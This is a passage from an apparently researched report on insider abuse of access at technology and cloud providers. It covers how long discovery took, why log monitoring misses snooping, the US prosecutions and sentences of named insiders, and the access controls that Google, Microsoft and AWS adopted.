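| Coinbase, selling records | September or December 2024 | 11 May 2025 | Monitoring in part, then an extortionist | About 5 to 8 months | May 2025 |
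| Google, copying documents | May 2022 | December 2023 | The company, after a later upload | About 19 months | March 2024 |
| Ring, watching through gift devices | March 2018 | August 2020 | A whistleblower | About 29 months | 2023 |

The table omits Uber, Facebook, Yahoo, ByteDance, Trend Micro and the Meta engineer because the date of the first abusive act in each case is unclear.

### Quick and slow discoveries

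The deletions at Cisco and Opexus were noticed without a search because customers lost a service they relied on. Opexus had apparently missed the Akhter brothers' less visible abuse 17 days earlier, when they looked up a complainant's password.

Two deletions are a small sample, but an older study had similar results. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), by researchers at the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of sabotage by insiders in important US industries between 1996 and 2002. In 63% of the cases someone noticed an irregularity in the data or the system, and in 42% a system failed (both happened in 10%). People outside the security staff, such as customers and supervisors, noticed 71% of the incidents.

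It is easier to notice the damage than to find out who caused it. One saboteur in the study, a software developer who had lost his job, used a former colleague's password three weeks later to deface the company's website, and the investigation failed to identify him. A month and a half after that, he came back, reset every password on the network and changed 4,000 prices. Similarly, Ubiquiti knew of the theft by January 2021, but the FBI did not search Nickolas Sharp's home until late March.

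Some of the saboteurs had also begun their abuse long before any damage occurred, with preparations that nobody spotted. One administrator planted a logic bomb, a hidden program that does its damage later. It wiped his employer's manufacturing software after the company had dismissed him.

Of the other 11 cases in the table, which involved reading or copying data, five lasted more than four months and five lasted three months or less. The dates for David Barksdale at Google are too vague to place his case in either group.

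In four of the five slow cases, discovery depended on someone other than the provider's security staff. This helps explain the delay, since outsiders usually see nothing until the culprit uses the data or talks about it. Barksdale taunted a victim, and Paige Thompson described her theft to a stranger. If either had kept quiet, the abuse would probably have gone on longer.

Several cases go against the pattern. xAI says it found its engineer's copying in its own logs within about three weeks. Yahoo noticed its engineer's break-ins, and Meta says it discovered the download of private photographs itself, but neither company has said when the activity began, so it isn't clear how long detection took. The scale of the activity probably helped both companies notice it.

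Internal checks at Google and Coinbase caught only part of the abuse. Google detected one of Linwei Ding's later uploads, and Coinbase caught individual support agents but not the campaign behind them.

Damage is not always obvious either. The intern whom ByteDance dismissed in 2024 had interfered with an AI model's training. Training runs often go wrong for innocent reasons, so his colleagues may have looked for a bug for some time before they suspected sabotage.

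### What larger collections of cases add

The most detailed figures on time to discovery come from a study of fraud in US banks and other financial firms. The Software Engineering Institute (2012), the part of Carnegie Mellon that includes CERT, did the study with the Secret Service, using funding from the Department of Homeland Security. It covered 67 insiders and, for comparison, 13 cases with no insider. In the 47 insider cases with usable dates, the fraud went undiscovered for an average of 32 months. The firms then took almost five more months to call in law enforcement.

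That average is longer than any time in the table. Many of the fraudsters repeatedly stole small sums, and each theft looked like an ordinary transaction. The cases that involved personal information are closer to those at Shopify and Coinbase, and they lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 19 for the rest. Schemes by customer-service staff lasted 10 months on average and those by technical staff 26, but the group included only four technical employees, so the difference may be due to chance.

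The study gives the method of detection for only a little over half of the cases. Among those, audits uncovered 41%, complaints from customers or suspicions among colleagues 39%, and fraud-detection software 6%.

Audits probably did so well because a bank's accounts have to balance. An auditor can find that $100,000 is missing, but a mailbox looks the same after an engineer has read it. The 6% for software may be out of date, since the cases are from 2005 to 2012 and companies have bought much more monitoring software since then. The Software Engineering Institute also pointed out that software may have stopped other frauds before they did damage, and those would not have become cases.

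### How common insider abuse is

Studies that start from known culprits cannot show how common such abuse is. The best-known source for that is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which pools incidents from almost a hundred organisations, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. It covers November 2024 to October 2025 and contains 22,624 confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which data reached someone not entitled to them. Verizon classed 766 of these (3.4%) as deliberate misuse of access.

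Verizon attributes 60% of that small share of misuse breaches to convenience rather than snooping or theft, for example when an employee emails company files to a private account to work from home. If that proportion holds for all 766 misuse breaches, about 300, or roughly 1.4% of all breaches, had some other motive.

The share fell from 8% in the 2024 edition to 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026, according to Verizon's summary. Verizon attributes part of the decline to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they can detect malicious insiders, so it is hard to say whether employees have become more honest.

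News reports often quote a larger figure, the share of breaches that involve anyone inside the organisation. That share was 12% in 2026 and 18% the year before. It was 35% in the 2024 edition, up from 20% in 2023, but 73% of those internal breaches in 2024 were mistakes such as sending a file to the wrong person, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Because the figure includes honest mistakes, it is a poor measure of abuse.

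Verizon's definitions also leave out some of the people in the table. It counts former employees as outsiders, so the engineer who deleted Cisco's machines five months after leaving would not be an insider. It counts hosting companies and outsourced support firms as "partners", a category that would probably include the support agents who sold Coinbase's records and a data-centre technician who copied a tenant's disk.

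Surveys that ask companies about their own experience give much higher numbers:

- Gurucul's *2026 Insider Risk Report* (2026) found that 90% of organisations had had at least one insider incident in the previous 12 months. Gurucul sells software for detecting insiders, so it benefits from a high number.
- Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) shows shares between 34% and 55% in surveys from 2004 to 2017. CERT, the Secret Service and the magazine CSO ran these surveys in partnership with KnowBe4, which sells security training.
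- Forrester's *Insider Incidents Can Happen To Anyone* attributes 22% of breaches in 2025 to internal incidents, nearly half of them malicious. Forrester is a research firm that advises companies on what technology to buy.

These figures do not necessarily contradict Verizon's, because the first two are shares of organisations and Verizon's is a share of breaches. A company with 20,000 employees may well have at least one insider incident every year and still suffer far more attacks from outside. The survey answers also depend heavily on what respondents count as an insider incident.

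Only one of the recent surveys gives a time to compare with the table. *Insider Threat Statistics*, a list on the blog of the security company Bright Defense, gives an average of 81 days to detect and contain an insider incident in 2025, a figure it takes from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Detection alone must have been quicker, since the figure includes containment. The 81-day average is shorter than the times in most of the slow cases, perhaps because the incidents that become news are unusually serious.

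### Why logs alone missed the snooping

At Twitter, and probably at Google in 2010, the logs held the evidence, but nobody used it until an outsider raised the alarm. Logs are very useful after an alarm, because finding out what one person did is far easier than finding the abusive entries among millions. Keeney and colleagues found that system logs helped to identify the culprit in 70% of the sabotage cases.

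In a hypothetical example, a provider has 2,000 support workers and engineers who each open 50 customers' accounts a day, making 100,000 lookups in total. Ten of these, or one in 10,000, are abusive. The provider installs an alarm that goes off for 90% of abusive lookups and 1% of legitimate ones.

On an average day, the alarm flags nine abusive lookups and about 1,000 legitimate ones, so less than 1% of alerts involve abuse. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the provider needs about 168 hours of checking a day, or 21 full-time reviewers. Because almost every alert would be false, the reviewers would soon be tempted to dismiss alerts without checking them properly.

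Abuse is hard to detect because only a small share of lookups are abusive (a low base rate). Even a 1% error rate across 99,990 legitimate lookups produces about 1,000 false alarms, far more than the handful of real cases.

A real alarm is also likely to be much less accurate than the one in the example. An engineer who snoops while he has a genuine ticket open, like the one who read the florist's letters, leaves a log entry that looks like any other. If the alarm goes off for 1% of such lookups and 1% of honest ones, reviewers will see one abusive lookup every ten days among 10,000 alerts, which is no better than picking entries at random.

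A provider can reduce false alarms by flagging only extreme behaviour, such as opening more than 1,000 accounts in a day. This rule would have caught Ali Alzabarah on his busiest day at Twitter but missed his colleague Ahmad Abouammo, who viewed three accounts. Twitter either had no such alarm or did not act on it, so the rarity of abuse does not excuse its failure to notice Alzabarah for months.

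Providers can also shrink the problem by checking people when the risk is higher, such as when they leave. If a tenth of the example provider's staff leave each year, that is 200 people, fewer than one per working day, and a reviewer could spend hours on each of them. Verizon recommends a simple review of recent activity when someone with access to sensitive data resigns or loses their job, and says such reviews have caught numerous breaches. This approach fits two cases in the table, since Google found Ding's earlier uploads after he resigned, and xAI found the copying it alleges after its engineer resigned. But a review at departure doesn't catch an employee who reads strangers' messages for years and stays.

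Researchers have tried to improve detection with machine learning, and many have tested their systems on a set of simulated company logs published by CERT. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 such studies from 2013 to 2025 for biases in their methods. Simulated logs are a natural choice because few companies would publish real ones. But the culprits in them behave as the designers imagined, so a high score does not show that the software would detect a real engineer who abuses access while working on an open ticket.

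### The cases nobody hears about

The table includes only cases in which the culprit was caught and the case became public. The studies have the same limitation. The Software Engineering Institute warned that its prosecuted cases may not be typical, since many offenders escape prosecution. Such cases are difficult, often involve small sums and bring relatively mild sentences, and a trial may damage the victim's public image. Keeney and colleagues added that companies may have too little evidence to go to the police.

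Companies have kept abuses quiet after learning of them. The public learned of Ring's 2017 case about six years later, and of Alzabarah's lookups almost three years after Twitter confronted him. A list of publicly known cases compiled in the summer of 2018 would have omitted both, although the companies had known about them for months or years. Capital One, by contrast, announced its breach 12 days after the first email, but by then the FBI was arresting the culprit.

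Providers' own monitoring probably catches more abuse than the public record shows. A company that catches an employee snooping can dismiss them and tell nobody, whereas a victim or journalist who finds out has no reason to protect the company. The public knows about the dozens of dismissals at Google and Facebook only from a leaked document and a book. Routine checks probably caught some of those employees, but neither company has said how many.

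The times in the table have the opposite bias and are probably too short, especially for recent years, because abuses that take years to detect have not had time to appear. Suppose 100 employees began to abuse their access in January 2025, and their employers will catch half of them within three months and the other half after five years. A list compiled at the end of 2026 would contain at most 50 of them, all caught within three months. This bias may partly explain why the two quickest discoveries of copying or recording in the table, at xAI and OpenAI, are also the two most recent, although AI companies may also be better at detecting abuse than Google was in 2010.

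The abuses most likely to be missing from the documented cases are those by staff who looked at a few accounts, copied nothing and told nobody. Surveys of employers will not find many of them either, because the employers do not know about them.

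## Prosecutions and sentences

At least six people in the cases described so far have received a criminal sentence: Reyes Ruiz of Yahoo, Sudhish Ramesh of Cisco, Nickolas Sharp of Ubiquiti, Ahmad Abouammo of Twitter, Linwei Ding of Google, and the former Amazon engineer Paige Thompson. Their sentences ranged from probation to six years in prison, though an appeals court has since set aside Abouammo's. Far more people, including the 52 Facebook dismissed, lost their jobs but are not known to have faced charges. One reason is that staff who delete or sell data are much easier to prosecute under US law than staff who only read it.

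### The laws that prosecutors used

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits, among other things, obtaining information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime.

Intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation carries up to ten years in prison if the damage causes one of the harms listed in the statute. The Department of Justice cited three of these in its indictment of the Akhter twins: losses of at least $5,000 in a year, damage to ten or more computers, and damage to a computer that the government uses for justice, defence or national security.

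Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications, and it carries up to 20 years in prison. Sharp's ransom note clearly fits this definition because he posed as an outside hacker. A related offence, honest-services fraud, covers employees who take bribes to betray their employer. It suits cases where staff sell access, because it applies whether or not their login was valid.

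A person who acts in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government must first notify the Attorney General, and failing to do so carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person passed on any secret. This helped them in the case against Abouammo, because they had no message in which he passed on a user's details.

Trade-secret theft covers information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others do not have it. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Each count of theft carries up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each count of espionage up to 15 years and a $5 million fine, according to CBS News' *Chinese national accused of stealing AI secrets from Google facing new charges*.

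### Van Buren and the employee with a valid login

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database he was allowed to use for his work. The request was part of an FBI sting. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction 6–3 in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021.

The case depended on what it means to exceed authorised access. Under the Act, a person exceeds authorised access by using a valid login to get information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that Van Buren was not entitled to look up a plate for a private purpose. He argued that the phrase covers only information that a person may not get from that computer at all.

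Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, agreed with Van Buren. She compared access to a gate that is either up or down, meaning that a person either may open a given file or database or may not, whatever their motive. She also objected that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer against company rules. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that permission normally depends on the circumstances. He gave the example of a valet, who may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride.

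The ruling makes it hard to prosecute many of the staff described so far under this part of the Act. Facebook gave all its employees access to users' data in 2015, and Ring gave its staff access to every customer's videos, so the men who looked at women there were using access they had been given. The engineer who read the florist's letters during an open support case would probably be safe from this charge too. David Barksdale might have had a good defence even before 2021, because the federal appeals court that covers Seattle adopted a similar reading in 2012.

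The Court did not decide whether a written policy can limit what a person is authorised to access, or whether only a technical barrier can. This matters to providers because they often give staff broad technical access and rely on rules to limit its use. If policies count, an engineer who opens an account outside his assigned cases may commit a crime. Otherwise, his employer can dismiss him, but prosecutors need another law. The Stored Communications Act may not help, because it exempts conduct that the provider itself authorised, which raises much the same question.

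*Van Buren* matters much less when staff destroy data. The offence of intentional damage depends on whether the person had permission to cause the damage, and employers do not permit engineers to sabotage their systems. Sharp pleaded guilty to this offence even though he was still employed and his login was valid. The ruling also did not protect Ruiz, who had cracked passwords, or Ramesh, who no longer worked at Cisco.

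British law is stricter. In 1999 the House of Lords held that an American Express employee acted without authority when she opened customers' accounts her employer had not assigned to her. The former Meta engineer under investigation in London could therefore face a charge even if his job allowed him to open some private pictures.

### Charges and outcomes

In the table, "none known" means that no charge has become public. The police or prosecutors may still have looked into the matter.

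| Person | Charges | Plea or verdict | Sentence or other outcome | Money owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes Ruiz, Yahoo | Computer intrusion | Guilty plea, 2019 | Five years' probation with home confinement | $118,456 restitution, $5,000 fine |
| Sudhish Ramesh, formerly Cisco | Unauthorised access and reckless damage | Guilty plea, 2020 | 2 years in prison | $15,000 fine |
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Foreign agent, wire fraud, money laundering, false records | Convicted on 6 of 11 counts, 2022; one since overturned | 42 months, set aside in 2024 | $242,000 forfeiture under the first sentence |
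| Paige Thompson, formerly AWS | Wire fraud, computer intrusion and damage | Convicted, 2022 | Time served and five years' supervision, imposed again in 2025 | $40,745,000 restitution |
| Nickolas Sharp, Ubiquiti | Computer damage, wire fraud, lying to the FBI | Guilty plea, 2023 | 6 years in prison | $1,590,487 restitution |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Trade-secret theft, economic espionage | Convicted on 14 counts, 2026; 7 remain | 12 months minus a day; appealing | Over $189,000 restitution, $25,000 fine |
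| Muneeb Akhter, Opexus | Computer fraud, wire fraud and others | Guilty plea, 2026, which he wants to withdraw | No sentence reported | Undecided |
| Sohaib Akhter, Opexus | Computer-fraud conspiracy, password trafficking, illegal gun possession | Convicted, 2026 | No sentence reported | Undecided |
| Angelo Martino, DigitalMint | A felony linked to ransom payments | Guilty plea, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
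| Nikhil Parekh, Wisetek | Theft of devices | Guilty plea | Unclear | Unclear |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter, and Ahmed Almutairi | Acting as foreign agents and related charges | Never tried | Outside the United States | None |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Intercepting conversations | Not guilty plea | Trial due in January 2027 | None |
| Tassilo Heinrich, alleged buyer of Shopify data | Wire-fraud conspiracy, identity theft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
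| Marquavious Britt, Atlanta server technician | Arrested in 2019 over an offer to sell access | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Former Meta engineer, London | Arrested in 2025; no charge reported by April 2026 | None | On bail in April 2026 | None |
| Former Coinbase support agent, Hyderabad | Arrested in 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| David Barksdale, Google | None known | None | Dismissed | None |
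| Other staff at Google and Facebook | None known | None | Dismissed | None |
| Josh Mohrer, Uber | None known | None | Disciplined | None; Uber paid $20,000 |
| Ring staff | None known | None | One dismissed, others unclear | None; Ring paid $5.8 million |
| ByteDance audit staff | None known | None | Dismissed or resigned | None |
| Trend Micro employee | None known | None | Dismissed | None |
| Shopify's two support workers | None known | None | Unclear | None |
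| CrowdStrike insider | None known | None | Dismissed | None |
| ByteDance intern | None known | None | Dismissed and sued | Damages claimed |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | None known | None | Civil suit and a temporary court order | Undecided |

Ruiz is the only person known to have been sentenced in these cases who looked through ordinary users' private data purely for his own interest. He avoided prison even though he had also broken into the accounts and copied sexual images from them.

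### How a judge sentenced Thompson twice

American federal judges begin with the Sentencing Guidelines, which convert the features of a crime into an offence level, and that level into a sentencing range in months. Judges must calculate the range but may depart from it if they explain why.

Thompson's offense level under the federal sentencing guidelines began at 7, the base for wire fraud. The loss of between $25 million and $65 million added 22. Two aggravating features added 2 each, and damaging computers added 4, bringing the total to 37. Two reductions of 2 levels each, probably for accepting responsibility and for having no criminal record, left her at 33. For a first offender, the guidelines range at that level is 135 to 168 months, or about 11 to 14 years. Prosecutors asked for 84 months.

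In October 2022, Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced Thompson to time served, about 100 days, and five years' probation. Prosecutors appealed, and in March 2025 the Ninth Circuit set the sentence aside. It held that Lasnik had put too much weight on Thompson's personal history and too little on the seriousness of her crime and the need to deter others. It concluded that a purely probationary sentence "does not meet the deterrence goal".

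In October 2025 Lasnik imposed time served again. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, he admitted he had done a "poor job of articulating the reasons" the first time, but still thought prison would be a "greater-than-necessary punishment". He also ordered 250 hours of community service and five years of supervision, three of them in home confinement.

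The judge's reasons were that Thompson had been unemployed and very depressed at the time of the crime, had not sold the data, and had not reoffended in the three years since her first sentence. He also cited her mental health and the difficulties of her gender transition, and doubted that she would get suitable medical care in prison under the administration's order on transgender inmates. He accepted the Ninth Circuit's points about deterrence but decided that other considerations outweighed deterrence in a "unique case".

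The judge's strongest point is that Thompson had not reoffended, because neither court had that evidence in 2022. He was less convincing when he credited her with alerting someone who could notify Capital One. Thompson had told that person she wanted to distribute the bank's data, and she does not seem to have asked that person to warn anyone. Prosecutors do not appear to have announced a second appeal, though the Ninth Circuit might well have doubted a sentence so close to the one it had rejected.

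Thompson was 39 at her resentencing, according to CyberScoop. To pay the full restitution by age 67, she would have to pay almost $1.5 million a year. The court expects her to live "paycheck to paycheck" until she reaches retirement age, so the victims will probably recover only a small part of the money.

### How Ding's 14 counts became seven

Ding's lawyers challenged the January 2026 verdict in two motions. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the first, which claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). On 20 August he threw out all seven economic espionage convictions and left the seven for trade-secret theft in place.

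The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that the judge, Chhabria, thought prosecutors had proved the theft but not that Ding meant or knew that it would help the Chinese government. The charges concerned files that Ding copied between May 2022 and April 2023, and Chhabria found too little evidence of such an intention during that period, according to his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme, and a document in which his company offered a computing platform suited to China's "national conditions", both date from later in 2023. They show what he hoped to do with the files once he had them, but are weaker evidence of his purpose when he took them.

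On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. Business Today (2026) reported a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

The Guidelines range was so low because it depends heavily on financial loss. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Google still had its documents, and there is no public evidence that a competitor built anything with them.

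At the sentencing, Chhabria called the crime a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". But in August he had written that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The two descriptions are compatible if he thought the copying was systematic and the plans for using the files were not.

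Ding's sentence was one day short of a year, which may matter because he is a Chinese national with permanent residence in the United States. US immigration law treats a theft conviction with a sentence of at least a year as grounds for deportation with very few exceptions, though he could face deportation on other grounds. He is appealing, and the State Department has also imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

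### What is left of the case against Abouammo

A jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, conspiracy, wire fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison that December. In December 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but set aside the sentence and ordered resentencing.

Abouammo then took one count to the Supreme Court, the one concerning the invoice he had created upstairs in his Seattle home while FBI agents waited. Prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco, where the investigation was based. The Constitution requires a crime to be tried where it was committed, and the dispute was over whether falsifying a document in one district to obstruct an investigation in another is also a crime committed in the second.

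On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit's judgment in *Abouammo v. United States* and returned the case to that court. This overturns Abouammo's conviction for making a false invoice, but the Court ruled only on the place of trial and did not find him innocent. *Smith v. United States* (2023) held that a trial in the wrong place does not prevent a second trial in the right one, so prosecutors may be able to charge him again in Seattle. They might see little point, since his more serious convictions remain.

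His convictions for acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, wire fraud and money laundering stand. He still has to be resentenced, and the judge probably cannot count the invoice as a separate conviction. Losing that count may not shorten his sentence much, because a judge may still consider a defendant's conduct during the investigation.

### The Akhters, Sharp and Alzabarah

Muneeb Akhter pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department. In his letters from prison, he calls his lawyer ineffective and asks to represent himself, Sims reported. Once a judge has accepted a guilty plea, a defendant must give a "fair and just reason" to withdraw it. Proof of bad legal advice might qualify, but regret does not.

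Sohaib Akhter faces up to 21 years in prison. After his trial in May, the Justice Department said the judge would sentence him on 9 September. In July it listed a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 without naming the brother, and no sentence for either brother had become public by early October. The maximum is a poor guide to Sohaib's eventual sentence, since Thompson's Guidelines range also ran to well over ten years.

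Sharp received a six-year sentence in May 2023, and no later ruling seems to have changed it. If he began serving it that year, it would end no later than 2029.

Alzabarah, who accessed more than 6,000 Twitter accounts, remains free and has not faced trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi government is unlikely to hand over a man it employed after he fled. Unless he travels to a country that would arrest him, the charges may remain open indefinitely. The other Twitter employee, who accessed three accounts, has spent years in court.

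### Whether punishment deters

Prosecutors in Thompson's case argued that home confinement would not deter others from similar crimes. The outcomes of these cases are a poor basis for judging that claim, because they vary with what prosecutors could prove, how much the victim lost and whether the culprit could leave the country. None of these is a good measure of how badly someone abused their access.

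Financial loss has the largest effect on the Guidelines range. Without the 22 levels for loss, Thompson's level would have been 11 and her range 8 to 14 months, less than a tenth of the actual range. Much of a victim's loss is the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and the offender cannot know that cost in advance. Reading a stranger's messages may cause no loss that counts under the Guidelines, even if it does serious harm, so a convicted snooper can expect a short sentence.

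Prison terms for sabotage and extortion look fairly consistent when cases outside cloud and technology providers are included. Daniel Rhyne, an infrastructure engineer at an industrial company in New Jersey, received a 32-month prison sentence in October 2026, according to Townsend (2026) in *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison*. He had used an administrator account to lock colleagues out of the network and demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000. He targeted the passwords of local administrator accounts used on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations, according to Clubic's *Il verrouille plus de 3 000 PC de son entreprise*.

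Ezekiel Dean Potter, who kept his passwords after leaving an Iowa school district and disrupted its systems for more than a year and a half, was sentenced to 21 months and must pay over $59,000 (SC Media's *Former IT employee sentenced to 21 months for school district cyberattack*). A data analyst in North Carolina who extorted a company he had contracted with was sentenced to two years (D'Annunzio (2026), in *NC Data Analyst Gets 2 Years In Prison For Extortion Scheme*). Ramesh's two-year sentence in the Cisco case is similar, but Sharp's six-year sentence is much longer. Sharp had asked for more money than Rhyne, lied to the FBI and planted false stories in the press, which may account for much of the difference.

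Even consistent sentences might not deter anyone. Measuring deterrence would require knowing how many staff abused their access before and after a well-publicised sentence, and providers do not publish those figures. People who considered abusing their access and decided against it also go unrecorded. Sharp began copying Ubiquiti's data in December 2020, the month a judge sent Ramesh to prison, but he may never have heard of Ramesh.

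The Akhters had already been to prison when they deleted the government's databases in 2025. Their 2015 sentences also included three years of supervised release each, according to the Department of Justice's *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*. Thompson, who avoided a prison term, had not reoffended by 2025. Three people are too few to support a conclusion about prison's effect on reoffending, and the twins may have been unusually reckless to begin with.

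In a 2013 review of decades of research on other crimes, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If this holds for abuse of privileged access, longer sentences would do little to deter snooping, because an engineer who looks up a former girlfriend probably does not expect anyone to notice. More reliable detection might deter more people, even if the only penalty were dismissal.

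Dismissal is also a much heavier penalty for some staff than others. A Google engineer fired over users' data loses a large salary and may struggle to find similar work. A support agent in Indore could allegedly earn months of pay from a few photographs, so the threat of dismissal would deter them much less. The buyers, who were in another country, may have had little fear of the Indian police.

The threat of an American prison is weakest for people who can count on a foreign government to protect them, as Alzabarah apparently could.

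## What providers changed to limit staff access

In 2010 Google promised to spend more time checking its logs. Log checks find abuse only after it has happened, and providers have since added controls that stop staff from opening or changing data. Google and AWS have published the most detail about these controls. Google describes the limits on its engineers in a technical paper (Google, 2024), but the only evidence of how well they work comes from Google itself. AWS paid an outside firm to review one of its designs.

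### Access that expires

Google engineers who run a service can belong to its production role, which can read, change and delete the service's data. Google acknowledges that permanent membership can lead to abuse, but says its site reliability engineers may not be able to do their jobs without any access. Under its "access on demand" system, engineers are eligible for a role but don't hold it permanently. When a fault needs hands-on repair, an engineer requests membership and gives a business reason, and another authorised person approves the request. The membership expires automatically, typically in less than a day.

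Time-limited access works best against credentials that still work after someone leaves. Sudhish Ramesh deleted Cisco virtual machines five months after he left, and his credentials would have been useless if they had required a new grant. Expiry would have helped less against Muneeb Akhter, who began deleting databases within minutes of his dismissal, because a grant from that morning could still have been active unless Opexus had cancelled it.

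The engineer's Tuesday access would have ended before he read the florist's letters on Wednesday. But her support case was still open, so he could have applied again with the same case number. Approval would have depended on how carefully someone read the second request.

### A second person's consent

*Zero Touch Prod*, by Google engineers Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), describes how multi-party approval works for a single command. An engineer sends the command to an intermediary program, which holds it and contacts an approval service. The service notifies the people who may approve the command, and the program runs it only after one of them has reviewed and approved it. Google already required a colleague to review code changes, and Czapiński and Wolafka asked why changes to the live system should be different.

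For its more sensitive services, Google also requires the engineer to cite an ongoing production emergency. This requirement would have made it hard for David Barksdale to justify opening a teenager's call log.

Approval works best against deletion. Engineers seldom need to delete many databases at once, and a colleague who received 96 such requests in an hour would probably ask why. Approval is weaker against improper reading of data, because a dishonest request can cite a real case number. It fails when the approver is complicit, as a colleague on ByteDance's audit team could have been.

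Approving each access request also suits engineers much better than support staff. At the hypothetical provider with 100,000 lookups a day, spending one minute on each approval would take almost 1,700 hours a day, the full-time work of about 210 people. A one-minute review would not catch much misuse.

### Changes made only through reviewed software

Google used to administer its machines through SSH, a tool for typing commands on a remote computer. It logged the commands and used software to detect malicious behaviour in them, but concluded that such detection is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion". The company has since removed this kind of access to live machines for most of its staff.

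The rule that replaced it, Zero Touch Prod, allows a change to the live system only if automation makes it, software checks it in advance, or an engineer uses an emergency route that leaves a record. Czapiński and Wolafka justified the rule by estimating the risk of outages. A service needs about 14 engineers to keep two on call at all times. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one such outage is about 1.4%. With 100 services and 1,400 engineers, it rises to about 75%.

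The 0.1% figure is an assumption, and the calculation treats each person's mistakes as independent. The same reasoning applies to malice. If one engineer in 1,000 would misuse wide access, a company that gives it to 1,400 people has about a three in four chance of including at least one who would misuse it. Careful hiring lowers that chance, but giving fewer people access lowers it more reliably.

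Google engineers now reach most live services through "safe proxies", programs that accept only a fixed set of commands. Harmless commands, such as listing how much memory a service uses, run immediately, while a command to delete data needs a colleague's approval. The proxy records who did what, when and why. It can also cap the number of requests, which Czapiński and Wolafka recommend to prevent anyone from copying or altering user data in bulk. A cap, like an alarm for heavy use, would have hindered Ali Alzabarah at Twitter but not Ahmad Abouammo.

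Before a program runs, Google checks that it came from code a colleague has reviewed, because an engineer could otherwise bypass the proxies by writing a program to fetch the data. Google applies the same rule to the program's settings. Czapiński and Wolafka noted that an engineer acting alone could still shut down a service or bring back an old version with a known security hole, so those actions also have to go through a proxy.

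Other checks depend on the state of the system. Google's software can prevent staff from stopping a service that users are still visiting, or limit how many machines change at once. A saboteur might get around the first check by blocking users beforehand, as Muneeb Akhter did with one database before deleting it. The limit on simultaneous changes would have been harder to avoid and would have given colleagues time to notice.

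The only published measure of how well these controls work concerns accidents. Czapiński and Wolafka's team reviewed a sample of Google's outage reports and estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it was meant to address. They said it saved significantly more than it cost to adopt. No provider appears to have published a comparable figure for abuse, such as the number of improper lookups before and after it introduced a control.

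### What customers can see and refuse

Google Cloud gives customers a log of staff access, so they learn about it afterwards. With Microsoft's Customer Lockbox for Azure, a support engineer who needs elevated access files a request, and someone at the customer approves or rejects it. The request lapses if nobody answers.

Requiring customer consent stops staff who have no open case with the customer, which includes most of the Facebook and Ring employees who looked at customers' data out of curiosity. It gives little protection once the customer has agreed. For example, a florist who wanted her invoices back would approve an engineer's request for access, and that approval might well cover her letters too.

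A log of staff access could help a small-business owner notice misuse that a reviewer at the provider might miss. The reviewer would see a file opened under a valid case number, but the owner would know that her letters to a divorce lawyer had nothing to do with a support case about broken invoices. However, few small businesses read these logs, and the owner has no way of finding access that the provider failed to record.

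Both features are part of business cloud services, and the people whose accounts Barksdale and Alzabarah opened had nothing similar. Microsoft also exempts emergencies and legal demands from Customer Lockbox, so customers cannot veto all access.

### Machines that nobody can log in to

A cloud company usually runs several customers' virtual machines on one physical computer, the host. A program called the hypervisor keeps them apart. On an ordinary host, an administrator who logs in may be able to inspect every customer's virtual machine.

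AWS removed staff logins to host servers in the Nitro System, which it launched in 2017. Separate hardware handles networking and storage, and AWS describes the remaining hypervisor as "deliberately minimized". Staff can send only certain commands to the host. AWS says even its most privileged operators work through interfaces that authenticate them, log their actions and give no access to customers' data or programs.

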